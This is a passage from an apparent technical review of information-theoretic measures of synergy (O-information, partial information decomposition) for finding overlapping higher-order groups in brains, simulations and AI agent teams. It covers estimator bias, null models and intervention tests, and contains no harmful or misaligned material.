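Bettencourt, Gintautas and Ham (2007), in *Identification of functional information subgraphs in complex networks*, take the opposite approach and require the smaller groups to be synergistic too. They choose a target $X$ and split the information that the sources $Y_1,\dots,Y_k$ carry about it into one term for each subgroup:

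$$-I(X;Y_1,\dots,Y_k)=\sum_i \Delta_i+\sum_{i<j}\Delta_{ij}+\dots+\Delta_{1\dots k}.$$

The term for a single source is minus its mutual information with the target. The term for a pair is $I(X;Y_1)-I(X;Y_1|Y_2)$, which is negative when synergy exceeds redundancy. The term for a larger group is $-I(X;Y_1,\dots,Y_k)$ minus the sum of the terms for all its smaller subgroups. A synergetic core is a set of sources whose term is negative, as are the terms for all its subgroups of two or more sources.

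Suppose software goes live only if three agents all approve it, and each decides by a fair coin toss. The term for each pair is −0.02 bits and the term for the trio is −0.08 bits, so the three agents form a synergetic core. If the target is instead the parity of the three votes, the term for the trio is −1 bit but the terms for the pairs are zero. The test requires the pair terms to be negative too, so the purest form of synergy among three sources fails it.

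The table below applies the four rules to sets from the examples.

| Set | Every removal raises the score | No removal lowers the score | No smaller synergistic set inside | Synergetic core for some target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ABDE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ABCD | No | Yes | No | No |
| ABCDE | No | No | No | No |
| ABC and a separate parity trio | Yes | Yes | No | No |

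Only the synergetic core rule identifies exactly the designed groups in the five-agent team, ABC and CDE. It selects them because they have three members, not because someone designed them. If the designer had instead imposed rules on ABC and ABDE, the synergetic core rule would still report ABC and CDE.

Bettencourt and colleagues applied their method to 62 neurons from mouse cortex, grown on a plate of electrodes. The search started from one target neuron and repeatedly added the neuron that provided the most new information about it. Five or fewer added neurons usually accounted for most of the reduction in uncertainty about the target. They mapped the groups around one neuron in detail and found that it belonged to many more redundant cores than synergetic ones. Several neurons in its synergetic groups were partly interchangeable with others that carried the same information.

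Interchangeable members cause what Hourican and colleagues call the echo problem. As with the copied inputs described earlier, an outsider with a strong pairwise link to one member of a synergistic group can replace that member and create an additional group. Suppose a sixth agent, F, copies A with a 10% chance of error. The set FBC then scores −0.53 bits, well past the 0.15 threshold. The researchers regard such groups as spurious and show that these groups change which variables look central in the resulting network. They propose a filter that excludes sets with overlapping information. Filtering out echoes would not remove ABDE, however, because it comes from two synergistic groups that share a member and involves no pairwise link.

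### Overlapping groups in the human brain

The most detailed search for overlapping synergistic groups so far is the 2023 brain study by Varley and colleagues. They used scans of 95 people at rest and divided the cerebral cortex into 200 regions. After removing the signal common to the whole brain, they combined all the scans into one table of correlations between regions. They used a second data set of 50 people as a check. They assumed that the signals were Gaussian, as THOI does.

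The cortex as a whole was strongly redundant, at about +114 bits in the main data set. To look for synergy inside it, the researchers drew 100,000 random sets of each size from 3 to 16 regions. Only 0.41% of the ten-region sets had negative scores, which indicate synergy. But 200 regions can form so many sets of ten that this share amounts to about 92 trillion sets.

These sets overlapped heavily. In a sample of 100,000 synergistic sets of ten, every region appeared at least once. If the sets were random, each region would appear in 5,000 of them on average, but several appeared in more than 10,000. When the researchers grouped the sets by how many members they shared, they found about ten clusters, each centred on regions that appeared often.

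Random sampling is likely to miss the most synergistic sets, so the team also ran simulated annealing 5,000 times for each set size from 3 to 30 regions. Each run took up to 10,000 steps, usually swapping one region per step. The lowest scores came from sets of 8 to 12 regions. Above 24 regions, the search found no synergistic sets in the main data. The 5,000 runs for sets of ten regions ended in 4,021 different sets, all with strongly negative scores. Publishing only the best set would therefore give the misleading impression that there is a single, well-defined group.

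The remove-one test shows that a set's size can overstate how many regions contribute to its synergy. About 99% of the four-region sets passed, as did 84% of the eight-region sets and 64% of the ten-region sets. At 15 regions only 0.04% passed, and no larger set did. The search still returned many larger sets with negative scores, but their synergy came from a smaller core of regions.

Neuroscientists usually divide the cortex into seven standard networks, such as the visual and frontoparietal networks. No set within a single network was synergistic, and sets spanning six or seven networks were the most likely to be. This is partly because each network groups regions whose activity is strongly correlated, which makes them redundant, whereas members of a synergistic set need to contribute different information. Strongly correlated regions rarely appeared in the same synergistic set (the rank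 correlation between link strength and joint appearances was −0.50). Anyone who clustered AI agents by the similarity of their outputs, then looked for synergy within each cluster, could miss it for the same reason.

The researchers describe the synergistic sets as a "shadow structure" that pairwise analysis overlooks. Under the Gaussian assumption, however, every score is a function of the pairwise correlations, so pairwise analysis misses these sets because it does not examine many correlations together, not because the correlations lack the information. The study therefore provides no evidence about parity-like synergy, which does not appear in the correlations.

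The result also depended on removing the common signal. When the researchers added increasing amounts of a shared signal back, the search could no longer recover the synergistic sets. A prompt shared by AI agents could cause a similar problem. But removing the shared signal by subtracting the team's average is risky in a small team, because the subtraction can itself create synergy. If three agents produce independent numerical scores and an analyst subtracts their average from each, the three results always add up to zero, so any two determine the third.

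Only a small share of sets in the brain are synergistic, but Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, found that synergy dominates nearly all large probability distributions drawn at random. For eight Gaussian variables, they needed more than a thousand draws to find one with a positive score. Their formula for one-bit variables gives an average of about −1.6 bits for ten variables, lower than the score of a perfect parity trio. They say it is unknown whether real systems lean towards synergy as strongly as random ones, and in the brain data most sets of ten leaned the other way. The sign of a score can therefore be very informative in one system and almost uninformative in another. An inspector should compare a suspicious set of agents with other sets of the same size from the same team, as well as with zero.

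### Scoring members instead of listing groups

A list of thousands of overlapping sets is hard to use, so some researchers summarize synergy by agent. *Network Representation of Higher-Order Interactions Based on Information Dynamics* (Mijatovic, Antonacci and colleagues, 2024) scores the whole network, each agent and each pair. For 100 agents, that makes 5,051 scores, compared with about 10³⁰ if every possible group were scored. An agent's score is its gradient. A pair's score is the balance of redundancy and synergy among the first agent, the second agent and all the others treated as a single unit.

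This summary hides the overlap in the five-agent team. The pairs A–B and D–E score −1 and all other pairs score 0, so someone reading the map literally would see two separate pairs and overlook C, the agent that connects them. C has no synergistic link to any other agent, and its own gradient is positive, because the others can work out its bit in two ways, from A and B or from D and E. C therefore looks redundant even though both designed groups depend on it.

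*Localizing synergies of hidden factors across complex systems* (Ontivero-Ortega, Mijatovic and colleagues, 2025) offers a method better suited to groups that share members. It uses factor analysis, which explains many observed variables as mixtures of a few independent hidden factors. It then computes the O-information of each observed variable together with the hidden factors. This score is negative only if the variable depends on at least two factors, so a negative score shows where the factors' influence overlaps. The method needs only one score per variable and no search through subsets. In brain scans with 268 regions and 17 factors, synergy was highest in networks associated with complex thought. However, factor analysis works from correlations, so it would find no factors in the five-agent team.

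### Interaction records as candidate groups

An inspector of AI agents may have a record of who communicated with whom, which brain researchers lack. This record can supply the candidate groups. It can also provide evidence about which parity rules a designer imposed, if A, B and C exchanged messages as a group but A, B, D and E never did.

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) built a record of this kind from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They treated the author of a post and everyone who commented on it within the same 60-minute window as one group, so an agent active in several threads belongs to several overlapping groups. The hypergraph in their main comparison has 23,840 agents and 49,519 groups, averaging about ten members each. That many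 agents could form more than two trillion triples, so the record greatly narrows the search.

However, taking part in the same thread is not synergy. The researchers give each group a "Hyperedge Irreducibility Score", which measures how equally active the members are across the platform, not whether the group is more than its parts. Three agents that each take part in ten threads score 1, whatever they write. If one agent takes part in 100 threads and the other two in one each, the group scores 0.03. Three agents that follow a parity rule and three that post at random would get the same score if they were equally active.

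The researchers' experiments illustrate the difference. They placed agents based on 22 language models in discussion groups of fixed shapes and asked them to consider adopting a norm about stating their confidence. Within each round of experiments, a given shape had almost the same score for every model. Yet the share of agents that adopted the norm ranged from almost none to almost all.

Many Moltbook threads may not be synergistic. The platform's average score was 0.41, compared with 0.69 for face-to-face contact at a conference, and Lu and colleagues describe a typical thread as one highly active agent broadcasting to commenters who do not interact. If each commenter responds only to the post, the post is a common driver. Liardi and colleagues proved that O-information can't be negative in a network with this structure. Ten agents in such a thread would form one group in the record, but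 their outputs would be redundant or independent.

Lu and colleagues flagged 66% of the active agents as probable puppets, or fake accounts, mostly because they posted in rapid bursts or repeated the same text. They report that removing these accounts reduced the average group from 9.93 members to 5.54. But their methods section gives an average of 5.21 before any removal, so it is unclear how much the puppets inflated the groups. Accounts that repeat one another's text are also likely to create echoes of any synergistic group that one of them belongs to.

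To find synergy using the record, an analyst would also have to search the subsets of agents within each thread, since a group of ten contains 968 subsets of three or more. They would need to see the same agents together many times, because a single thread provides only one joint outcome. Groups that meet once cannot be scored, and agents that coordinate through private messages or a shared file would never appear as candidates.

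## What a synergistic score says about the cause

A synergistic score doesn't show whether any rule ties agents' choices together. A log of messages doesn't either, though it can narrow down which agents might form a group. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, distinguish the mechanism that produces a system's states from its behaviour, the statistical pattern in those states. O-information and partial information decomposition describe only the pattern. A system can show synergy without any group mechanism, or have a group mechanism that produces little synergy.

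### What counts as a group mechanism

Suppose agents 1 and 2 both influence agent 3. Sánchez, Papamarkou and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics*, call the influence pairwise if it splits into a separate contribution from each source:

$$\phi(x_1,x_2)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2).$$

If no functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ make this true, the influence is a group mechanism. An agent that adds two colleagues' ratings is under two pairwise influences, but one that multiplies them follows a group mechanism, because the effect of each rating depends on the other. Other group mechanisms include the parity rule and the rule that software goes live only if two agents both approve it.

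Pérez-Reche points out that the classification depends on which variables the description includes. If several agents interact only through a shared resource, each link between an agent and the resource may be pairwise. Leaving out the resource can make the same system look as if a group rule connects the agents.

### Pairwise rules that conflict

Rosas and colleagues give the example of three small magnets that each point up or down, where every pair tends to point in opposite directions (antiferromagnetic coupling). This coupling produces the frustrated trio described earlier, which scores −0.17 bits if the three never all match and the other six outcomes are equally likely. The trio's total correlation is 0.42 bits, while its three pairwise mutual informations add up to only 0.25 bits. Weaker coupling produces much less synergy. If each unanimous outcome is half as likely as each of the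 others, the score is only about −0.005 bits.

Fitting a pairwise maximum-entropy model, the most random joint distribution that matches every pair, is a more specific test than the sign of the score. For the frustrated trio, this model reproduces the real distribution exactly, so the data can be explained without a group rule. For the parity trio, the model gives three independent coins, which is clearly wrong. Pérez-Reche describes how such a model was sufficient for groups of about ten neurons in the retina but failed for larger populations. The model can also fail because of a hidden variable, or because of pairwise rules in a system that never reaches equilibrium, so a failure does not prove that there is a group mechanism.

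Caprioglio and Berthouze show that frustration can develop without being built into a fixed network, through heterophily, the tendency to move away from similar neighbours and towards dissimilar ones. In the smallest version of their model, three agents each hold a yes-or-no opinion on three questions, and two agents count as similar if they agree on at least two questions. An agent adjusts its opinions by comparing itself with one neighbour at a time, so every rule is pairwise.

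The synergy comes from a constraint on how three agents' answers can combine. On any question, they either all agree or split two against one, so either zero or two pairs disagree. The total number of pairwise disagreements across all the questions is therefore even. If every pair prefers to disagree on exactly one question, they can't all do so, because the total would be three. One pair must instead disagree on zero or two questions.

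The result depends on how much weight the agents give to similar neighbours compared with dissimilar ones. When similar neighbours get between a quarter and half of the weight, one pair ends up with two disagreements, and Caprioglio and Berthouze's formulas give a score of −0.34 bits. The score is +0.25 below that range and +0.83 above it. Agents with the opposite tendency, who move towards similar neighbours, score between +1.8 and +3.

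Time-lagged measures have the same problem. In a simulated society of 20 people divided into hostile camps, polarization fell when most of the people were heterophilous, and total dynamical O-information soon became negative, which indicates synergy. A developer who tells AI agents to avoid repeating one another's answers might therefore create synergy by accident, using only pairwise instructions.

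### Causes outside the group

Agents that never interact can still depend on one another if they respond to the same surroundings. Abril-Bermúdez, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior*, model three variables that each drift at random. Each one receives its own noise and also responds to a shared source of noise, with a strength $f_k(t)$ that may change over time. Without interactions, the variables are jointly Gaussian, and their O-information depends only on their three correlations, written here as $u$, $v$ and $w$:

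$$\Omega=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1-u^2-v^2-w^2+2uvw}{(1-u^2)(1-v^2)(1-w^2)}.$$

For three Gaussian variables, the score is always negative when the product of their pairwise correlations is negative, but it can have either sign when the product is positive.

Abril-Bermúdez and colleagues prove a no-go theorem: if every variable's response to the shared noise is constant over time, the score cannot be negative. The reason is that a single number, the total shared noise so far, then explains all the correlations. If $a_k$ is the correlation of variable $k$ with that number, then the correlation between variables 1 and 2 is $a_1a_2$, and so on. When all three variables respond to the noise, the score has the same sign as

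$$2-a_1^2-a_2^2-a_3^2+a_1^2a_2^2a_3^2,$$

which is never negative.

The theorem no longer applies when the variables respond at different times. Suppose three trading agents read the same news feed but never communicate. The first reacts to news all day, the second only in the morning and the third only in the afternoon. If morning and afternoon news are independent, the second and third agents are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with the first. When both correlations are 0.5, the score is −0.08 bits. The first agent combines two pieces of news that the others hold separately, although no agent influences another. Abril-Bermúdez and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement, with one constant response, one that faded quickly and one that built up later. The score started positive and became negative.

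Synergy can also arise when the shared influence is constant but the variables interact. In another simulation, one variable responded negatively to the sum of all three. This interaction is pairwise by the definition above, yet the score went from positive to negative, and it did so sooner and more strongly than when the variable responded to the product of all three.

The no-go theorem also requires the shared influence to be Gaussian, which instructions to AI agents usually are not. Suppose a hidden scheduler picks one of the four rows of the parity table at random each round and sends each agent its bit. The agents only follow instructions and never communicate, but they score −1, the lowest possible score for three one-bit agents. If an analyst adds the scheduler's choice to the record as a fourth variable, the score becomes +1. A negative score can therefore mean that the analyst has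 left the source of the agents' instructions out of the record.

### Common effects and discarded rounds

Adding the wrong variable can be just as misleading as leaving one out. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi and colleagues consider independent variables $X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}$ together with one more, $X_n$, that depends on them in any way at all. They prove that

$$\Omega=-\text{DTC}(X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}\,|\,X_n)\le 0.$$

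The score is zero or negative because knowing a common effect makes its independent causes informative about one another. If two agents each toss a coin and a dashboard shows that the total is 1, then seeing one agent's bit reveals the other's. The two agents and the dashboard score −0.5 bits. Ten coin-tossing agents score zero by themselves and about −7.3 bits with their total included, close to the −8 bits of a ten-agent parity group. Analysts should therefore keep totals, averages and joint success scores out of the group being scored, unless they are studying how the agents determine that outcome.

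Selecting data according to a common effect has a similar result, even if the effect is not in the data. Statisticians call this selection bias, or Berkson's paradox. Suppose three agents toss coins and an analyst discards every unanimous round as uninformative. The remaining rounds have the same distribution as the frustrated trio and score −0.17. Keeping only successful runs in a log could create synergy in the same way.

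Pérez-Reche also warns about time resolution. If A messages B, B then messages C, and C later messages A, a log that combines events by the hour may show these as one three-way meeting. False alarms can also come from independent agents that repeat themselves, as described earlier, and from sampling error in short records.

### How common negative scores are

An inspector needs to know how often negative scores appear anyway before treating one as evidence. Liardi and colleagues found that about 63% of all possible combinations of three Gaussian correlations give a negative score. For eight Gaussian variables, they needed more than a thousand random draws to find a positive score. They also studied one-bit variables with randomly drawn joint distributions, where all distributions were equally likely. By their formula, the average score is about −0.05 bits for three such variables, and in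 large systems each further variable lowers it by about 0.28 bits.

Given these figures, a negative score is weak evidence of a group mechanism. Suppose a group mechanism always produces a negative score, and trios without one have correlations drawn at random. A negative score would then be only 1/0.63, or about 1.6, times as likely with a group mechanism as without one. An inspector who started with even odds would end up 61% confident that the trio had a group mechanism. With eight variables, the score would provide almost no evidence.

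However, Liardi and colleagues don't claim that real systems resemble random draws. Evolution may favour redundancy because redundancy protects against errors, while other processes may push physical systems towards synergy. In the brain study described earlier, only 0.41% of randomly chosen ten-region sets had negative scores. At that rate, by the same reasoning, a negative score would be up to about 240 times as likely with a group mechanism as without one. The usual rate may differ for teams of AI agents, and an inspector could estimate it by scoring many ordinary teams.

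Some common structures can't produce a negative score at all. Liardi and colleagues prove this for every tree-structured model, meaning one in which each variable depends directly on at most one other. Trees include broadcasts, like the Moltbook threads described earlier, and relays, where each agent passes a message to the next. For a relay, the score is

$$\Omega=\sum_{j=2}^{n-1} I(X_{j-1};X_{j+1}),$$

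the sum of the mutual informations between agents two steps apart. If three agents relay a random bit with a 10% chance of error at each step, the score is +0.32 bits. A truly negative score therefore rules out a tree among the recorded variables. It doesn't rule out a tree with an unrecorded source, as the hidden scheduler shows.

Many standard statistical methods have the opposite problem and miss synergy. When Liardi and colleagues generated distributions with group structure and fitted pairwise models to them, the fitted models had higher O-information and lower S-information than the originals. This suggests that the fit lost synergy rather than just adding redundancy. The loss grew with the number of variables, even though the fitted averages and covariances were typically within 1% of the originals. An inspector could check for this loss by scoring both the data and a pairwise model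 fitted to it. The frustrated trio scores −0.17 in both, whereas the parity trio scores −1 in the data and 0 in the model.

### Simulations with known groups

Researchers can test the measures on simulated systems whose groups they have chosen. Robiglio and colleagues did this with two models of 200 nodes, in which each node had about 20 pairwise links and belonged to about six groups of three. In the first model, the nodes were magnets that tended to match their neighbours, and an added interaction favoured states in which all three members of a group matched. The second modelled social contagion. A person could pick up an idea from a single contact, or from the other two members of a group if both held it.

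The researchers calculated total dynamical O-information for the true groups, for triples in which every pair was linked but no group rule applied, and for randomly chosen triples. All three kinds had negative scores, so the sign alone did not identify the groups. As the group rule became stronger, the true groups became clearly more synergistic than the other triples. The sum of the transfer entropies between pairs hardly distinguished the true groups from the other linked triples.

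This difference appeared in only part of the parameter range. In the magnet model, the group reward had to be strong enough (above about 0.5 in the model's units) and the pairwise coupling weaker than 1. With stronger pairwise coupling, the magnets all lined up and the triples became redundant. In the contagion model, the group infection rate had to be high enough and the idea had to survive in the population. Stronger pairwise influence made the true groups stand out more in the magnet model and less in the contagion model.

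The magnet model has a problem that affects how to read its results. If each magnet's state $s$ is +1 or −1, the reward for all three matching is proportional to

$$\tfrac14\,(1+s_1s_2+s_1s_3+s_2s_3),$$

which equals 1 when all three match and 0 otherwise. This is a sum of pairwise terms, so by the definition above the "true groups" are just triples with stronger pairwise links. The extra synergy in this model is therefore another example of synergy from pairwise rules. The contagion model does include a real group mechanism, because two infected members of a group have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

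In a supplement to the paper, the researchers used the scores to detect groups, assuming that an investigator already knew all the pairwise links and the average number of groups per node. About 400 of the roughly 1,330 linked triples were true groups, and the method labelled the 400 most synergistic triples as groups. In the favourable part of the parameter range, about 90% of the labels were correct in the contagion model and about 70% in the magnet model, compared with 30% for random guessing. Even at 90%, the method mislabelled about 40 triples as groups and missed about 40 true ones, despite how much the investigator knew in advance.

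Sánchez and colleagues' benchmark tests more measures and a different kind of mechanism. Its basic version has four nodes with continuous signals. Nodes 1 and 2 jointly push node 0 by an amount proportional to the product of their states. The researchers can turn off this group term and leave everything else unchanged, including the random noise, to see what each measure gives without it. The results below are for a fairly strong group term, which they chose because S-information detected it in every run.

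| Task | Most successful measure | Success | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that the group term is on | S-information and pairwise mutual information | 100% | about 5% |
| Pick the right trio out of 4 | S-information | 93% | 25% |
| Identify the two sources and the target, out of 12 options | Synergy using minimum mutual information | 55% | 8% |
| Pick the right trio out of 560, in a 16-node network | S-information and O-information combined | 45% | 0.2% |

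O-information did much worse on its own. It detected the group term in 58% of runs and picked the right trio out of four at most 38% of the time. Its average value was −0.75 with the group term on and −0.63 with it off, so most of the score was there without the group mechanism. Someone who saw only the first figure might easily credit that mechanism with all of the synergy. Part of the score may also be estimation error. Methods that assume Gaussian signals rarely detected the term, because the product of two Gaussian signals centred on zero has no correlation with either of them.

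Pairwise mutual information did so well because adding the group term changes the target's signal, which also changes the target's relationship with each source. A pairwise measure can therefore detect a change without showing that a group mechanism caused it. In a separate test, the researchers compared the product with a pairwise alternative of similar strength, in which each source made its own nonlinear contribution. O-information distinguished the two in all 400 test runs, with about 5% false alarms, while S-information did so in 89%. However, the measures only had to tell the product apart from one known alternative, and a real investigator would face many unknown ones.

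The benchmark also tested groups that share members. In the 16-node network, the researchers scored each ranking from close to 0, when the true groups were far down, to 1, when they were at the top. The combined measure scored 0.33 for two groups with no members in common, 0.36 for two that shared a source, and 0.08 for two that shared a target. With four groups acting on one target, it scored 0.03. The comparison isn't perfect, because the layouts also differed in which nodes received outside input. Still, it suggests that overlapping groups are hardest to detect when several of them influence the same agent, such as a coordinator that takes advice from several committees.

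Larger groups were even harder to identify. After the researchers adjusted the strength of the group term so that adding members did not weaken it, S-information could detect the presence of a group of four or five almost every time, but finding its members was much more difficult. With one of the easier group rules, the combined measure gave the true group of four a median rank of about 105th out of 1,820 candidates, and no measure ever ranked the true group of five first.

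### Intervening on the members

Pérez-Reche suggests several ways to get beyond statistical patterns, including recording possible hidden causes and observing the system at a finer time resolution. He considers perturbing a candidate group, where possible, the most decisive evidence. In the parity trio, for example, at least four different arrangements produce the same record for agents A, B and C, with an even number of ones in every round. Their records differ once an experimenter replaces one agent's bit with a coin toss before any other agent reads it.

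| Source of the pattern | Still even after replacing A? | After replacing B? | After replacing C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C computes the parity of A and B | Yes | Yes | No |
| B computes the parity of A and C | Yes | No | Yes |
| A hidden scheduler sends each agent its bit | No | No | No |
| The analyst keeps only the rounds with an even number of ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Here "no" means the number of ones is even only about half the time. In the first arrangement, C responds when the experimenter sets A or B, but neither A nor B responds when the experimenter sets C. In the scheduler's case, no agent responds to a change in another, which shows that the agents do not influence one another. The experimenter can confirm the group mechanism in the first arrangement by setting A and B to all four combinations. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises C's output when B is 0 and lowers it when B is 1, so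 their influence on C cannot be a sum of separate contributions.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that let a language model use information from other parts of a text. They found that synergy was concentrated in the middle layers, while the early and late layers were more redundant. Untrained models lacked this arrangement. Disabling the synergistic components changed the models' behaviour and reduced their performance disproportionately. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone because it shows that the models depend on the components the measure picked out.

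The damage from disabling these heads does not show that they form a group. The study measured synergy between pairs of heads, so it identified heads that tend to combine information with one other head and would miss synergy that appears only among three or more. Disabling a head also gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, which could itself cause damage, and a head can be important on its own.

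Disabling two heads separately and then together would help with this last point. If the model depends on the parity of the two heads, losing either one does as much damage as losing both. If the heads are copies, losing one does little damage and losing both does a lot. If they contribute independently, the damage from losing both is roughly the sum of the damage from losing each. The same test works on a team of AI agents, and is easier there than in a brain because an experimenter can replace one agent's messages with random ones and rerun the task as often as necessary.

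## Estimating synergy from limited records

The worked examples so far use exact probabilities, but a log of agents' outputs contains only counts. In a short record, chance patterns in those counts tend to push the estimated O-information below zero, so independent agents can look synergistic.

### Why chance looks like synergy

Suppose three agents each toss a fair coin every round. All eight joint outcomes are equally likely, but the chance that eight rounds produce each outcome exactly once is only 0.24%. Usually some outcomes repeat and others never appear, so the record looks less varied than the underlying distribution.

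The plug-in estimator puts the observed frequencies straight into the entropy formula, so on average its entropies are too low. La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *To BEE or Not to BEE*, give the approximate size of the error in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

$$E[\hat H] \approx H - \frac{m-1}{2N}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of states that can occur and $N$ is the number of independent rounds. For $n$ independent fair bits, $m$ is 2 for a single agent, $2^{n-1}$ for the group with one agent missing, and $2^n$ for the whole group. The true O-information is zero, so substituting these errors into its entropy formula gives the bias:

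$$-\frac{(n-2)(2^n-1)+n\left[1-(2^{n-1}-1)\right]}{2N}=\frac{2^{n-1}(4-n)-n-2}{2N}\ \text{nats}.$$

A second derivation confirms this. In any finite record, the parity of a set of $k$ agents is even in slightly more or slightly less than half of the rounds. Each imbalance adds an average of $(2-k)/(2N)$ nats to the score, in proportion to the $2-k$ bits that a perfect parity group of $k$ agents scores. Five agents form ten triples, five sets of four and one set of five, so the numerators sum to −10 − 10 − 3 = −23, which matches the numerator in the formula.

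| Independent agents | Bias in nats | Bias in bits | After 100 rounds (bits) | After 10,000 rounds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5/N | −0.72/N | −0.007 | −0.00007 |
| 5 | −11.5/N | −16.6/N | −0.17 | −0.0017 |
| 10 | −1,542/N | −2,225/N | formula fails | −0.22 |

The formula holds only when $N$ is far larger than $2^n$. For ten agents and 100 rounds it gives −22 bits, although the lowest possible score is −8. Computing the expected entropies directly gives about −2.3 bits after 100 rounds, −3.5 after 300 and −2.6 after 1,000. So after 300 rounds, ten agents that ignore one another typically score lower than a perfect parity group of five, which scores −3. The bias is smallest after 100 rounds only because the nine-agent entropies, which O-information subtracts, are also much too low.

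### More possible outputs, more rounds

Agents often choose among more than two outputs. For three independent agents with $K$ equally likely outputs each, the same calculation gives a bias of $-(K-1)^3/(2N)$ nats, so going from two outputs to ten multiplies the bias by 729.

Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, measured the bias in simulated triples, sorting each variable's values into $K$ bins, with $K$ between 2 and 50. With 50 bins and 10,000 samples, the estimated O-information of independent triples was about −3.11 bits, closer to the lowest possible value, −5.64, than to the true value of zero. The 10,000 samples were too few to cover the 125,000 joint states that 50 bins per variable allow. The bias was worst when the number of samples lay between $K^2$ and $K^3$.

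Three copies of one variable, by contrast, had almost no bias once there were more samples than bins. Perfectly synergistic triples scored too high because their leave-one-out entropies were also too low. A short record can therefore understate real synergy and create false synergy elsewhere, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

The Miller–Madow correction adds $(m-1)/(2N)$ to each entropy estimate, where $m$ is the number of possible states. It assumes the record is long enough for most of these states to have appeared several times. Analysts rarely know $m$, so they usually count the states they have seen, which gives too low a number in a short record. Gehlen and colleagues found that the correction removed only part of the bias for independent triples, and increased the bias when there were fewer than about $K^2$ samples. They recommend also simulating independent triples with the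 same numbers of samples and bins, and using the scores of those triples as the benchmark instead of zero.

The correction was then applied to health data on 1,684 people in Finland, with ten bins per variable. Simulated triples of independent variables averaged −0.377 bits before correction and −0.142 after. The scores of the real triples peaked at almost the same values, so most of the triples that looked synergistic were probably close to independent. Eighteen of the 20 lowest-scoring triples included a ratio, such as the share of triglycerides in a type of cholesterol particle. These were truly synergistic but medically uninteresting, since the ratio follows from the quantities used to calculate it. After ratios, sums and averages were removed, the five lowest-scoring triples were the same with and without the correction.

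A long record can be necessary even when bias is small. In *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, Danovski, Meloni and Starnini (2026) simulated an infection among 200 people that could spread through single contacts or whole groups. Even for three people, each either infected or not, they needed about 10,000 samples to see the patterns clearly. With that many samples, the bias for three fair bits is negligible, so they probably needed a long record because the group effects were weak.

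Sets of people contained in a true group, or containing one, also had unusual scores. This could help an inspector with a short log, because triples need fewer rounds to score and may show traces of a larger group that contains them, though not if the group follows a pure parity rule. Average synergy was the most reliable measure for finding a group's exact size. It is the information that all the other members together carry about one member's next state, minus the most they carry with one of them left out, averaged over the members.

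### What the other estimators assume

The **Jeffreys correction** adds half an imaginary observation to every joint state. It assumes that the analyst knows which states are possible and that each should receive the same addition. For three yes/no agents this adds only four imaginary rounds, but for ten it adds 512, which would far outnumber the real rounds in a log of 100. The imaginary rounds also make real synergy look weaker. After 100 real rounds, a perfect parity trio scores about −0.86 instead of −1.

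La Torre and colleagues compared 18 entropy estimators on randomly generated distributions. The Chao–Shen estimator, one of the two best, uses the number of states seen only once to estimate how much probability belongs to states not yet seen. The following mean squared errors, in squared nats, are for mutual information estimated from 64 samples of variables with 256 joint states.

| Estimator | Mean squared error |
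|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.67 |
| Miller–Madow | 0.50 |
| Jeffreys | 0.68 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.09 |
| Chao–Wang–Jost | 0.07 |

They also tested conditional mutual information, but their printed formula has two signs reversed, so those results are harder to rely on. They did not test O-information. The errors in its entropy terms partly cancel, so an estimator that improves each entropy estimate might not improve the O-information estimate by as much.

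Gaussian methods estimate only averages and correlations, so they miss parity rules. Belloli and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, which assumes that the dependence between variables is Gaussian but assumes nothing about each variable's own distribution. For ten agents, this requires estimating 45 correlations instead of 1,023 probabilities. The first-order bias also disappears, because chance correlations between pairs have a weight of 2 − 2 = 0 in O-information.

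**Score-based neural estimation** avoids both bins and the Gaussian assumption. Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2024), in *SΩI*, add random noise to the variables and train a neural network to recover the original values. If the variables depend on one another, the network does better when it sees them all together than when it sees each one alone. Writing $X_t$ for the variables after adding noise of variance $2t$, they obtain total correlation from the difference between the two reconstructions:

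$$\text{TC}=\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{4t^2}\,E\left\| E[X|X_t]-\left(E[X_i|X_{i,t}]\right)_{i=1}^{n}\right\|^2dt.$$

A similar comparison, in which the network receives clean values of all the other variables, gives S-information. O-information is then twice the total correlation minus S-information. The method assumes continuous variables and enough data to train the network well. It would suit agents that report numerical estimates better than agents that vote yes or no. A poorly trained network could make the estimates too high or too low.

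### Simple models that hide synergy

Analysts can reduce false alarms by fitting a simpler model and measuring synergy in the model instead of in the raw counts, but they may then miss real synergy. Liardi and colleagues found in *Statistical Dark Matter* that fitted pairwise models lose synergy even when they reproduce averages and covariances almost exactly. A pairwise model has no terms for dependence among three or more variables, so it can contain only the synergy that its pairwise terms imply.

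Liardi and colleagues varied the three pairwise couplings among three yes/no variables over a regular grid, and 45% of the resulting models had negative scores.

Factor analysis, which explains many variables through a few hidden ones, also loses synergy. In tests with 9 and 30 variables, using fewer factors raised O-information and lowered S-information, more so with 30. In the extreme case of a single Gaussian factor behind three variables, the no-go theorem described earlier means that the model can never have a negative score, whatever the data. An inspector who summarized a team of agents by one "team performance" factor before looking for synergy would have ruled it out in advance.

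### Choosing what to compare a score with

A null model gives the scores to expect when a particular structure is absent, and the right one depends on the question. To test for any dependence between agents, the surrogate data should preserve the patterns in each agent's own behavior, which can be done by shifting each agent's record in time by a different amount. To test for dependence beyond pairs, data simulated from a fitted pairwise model are more suitable.

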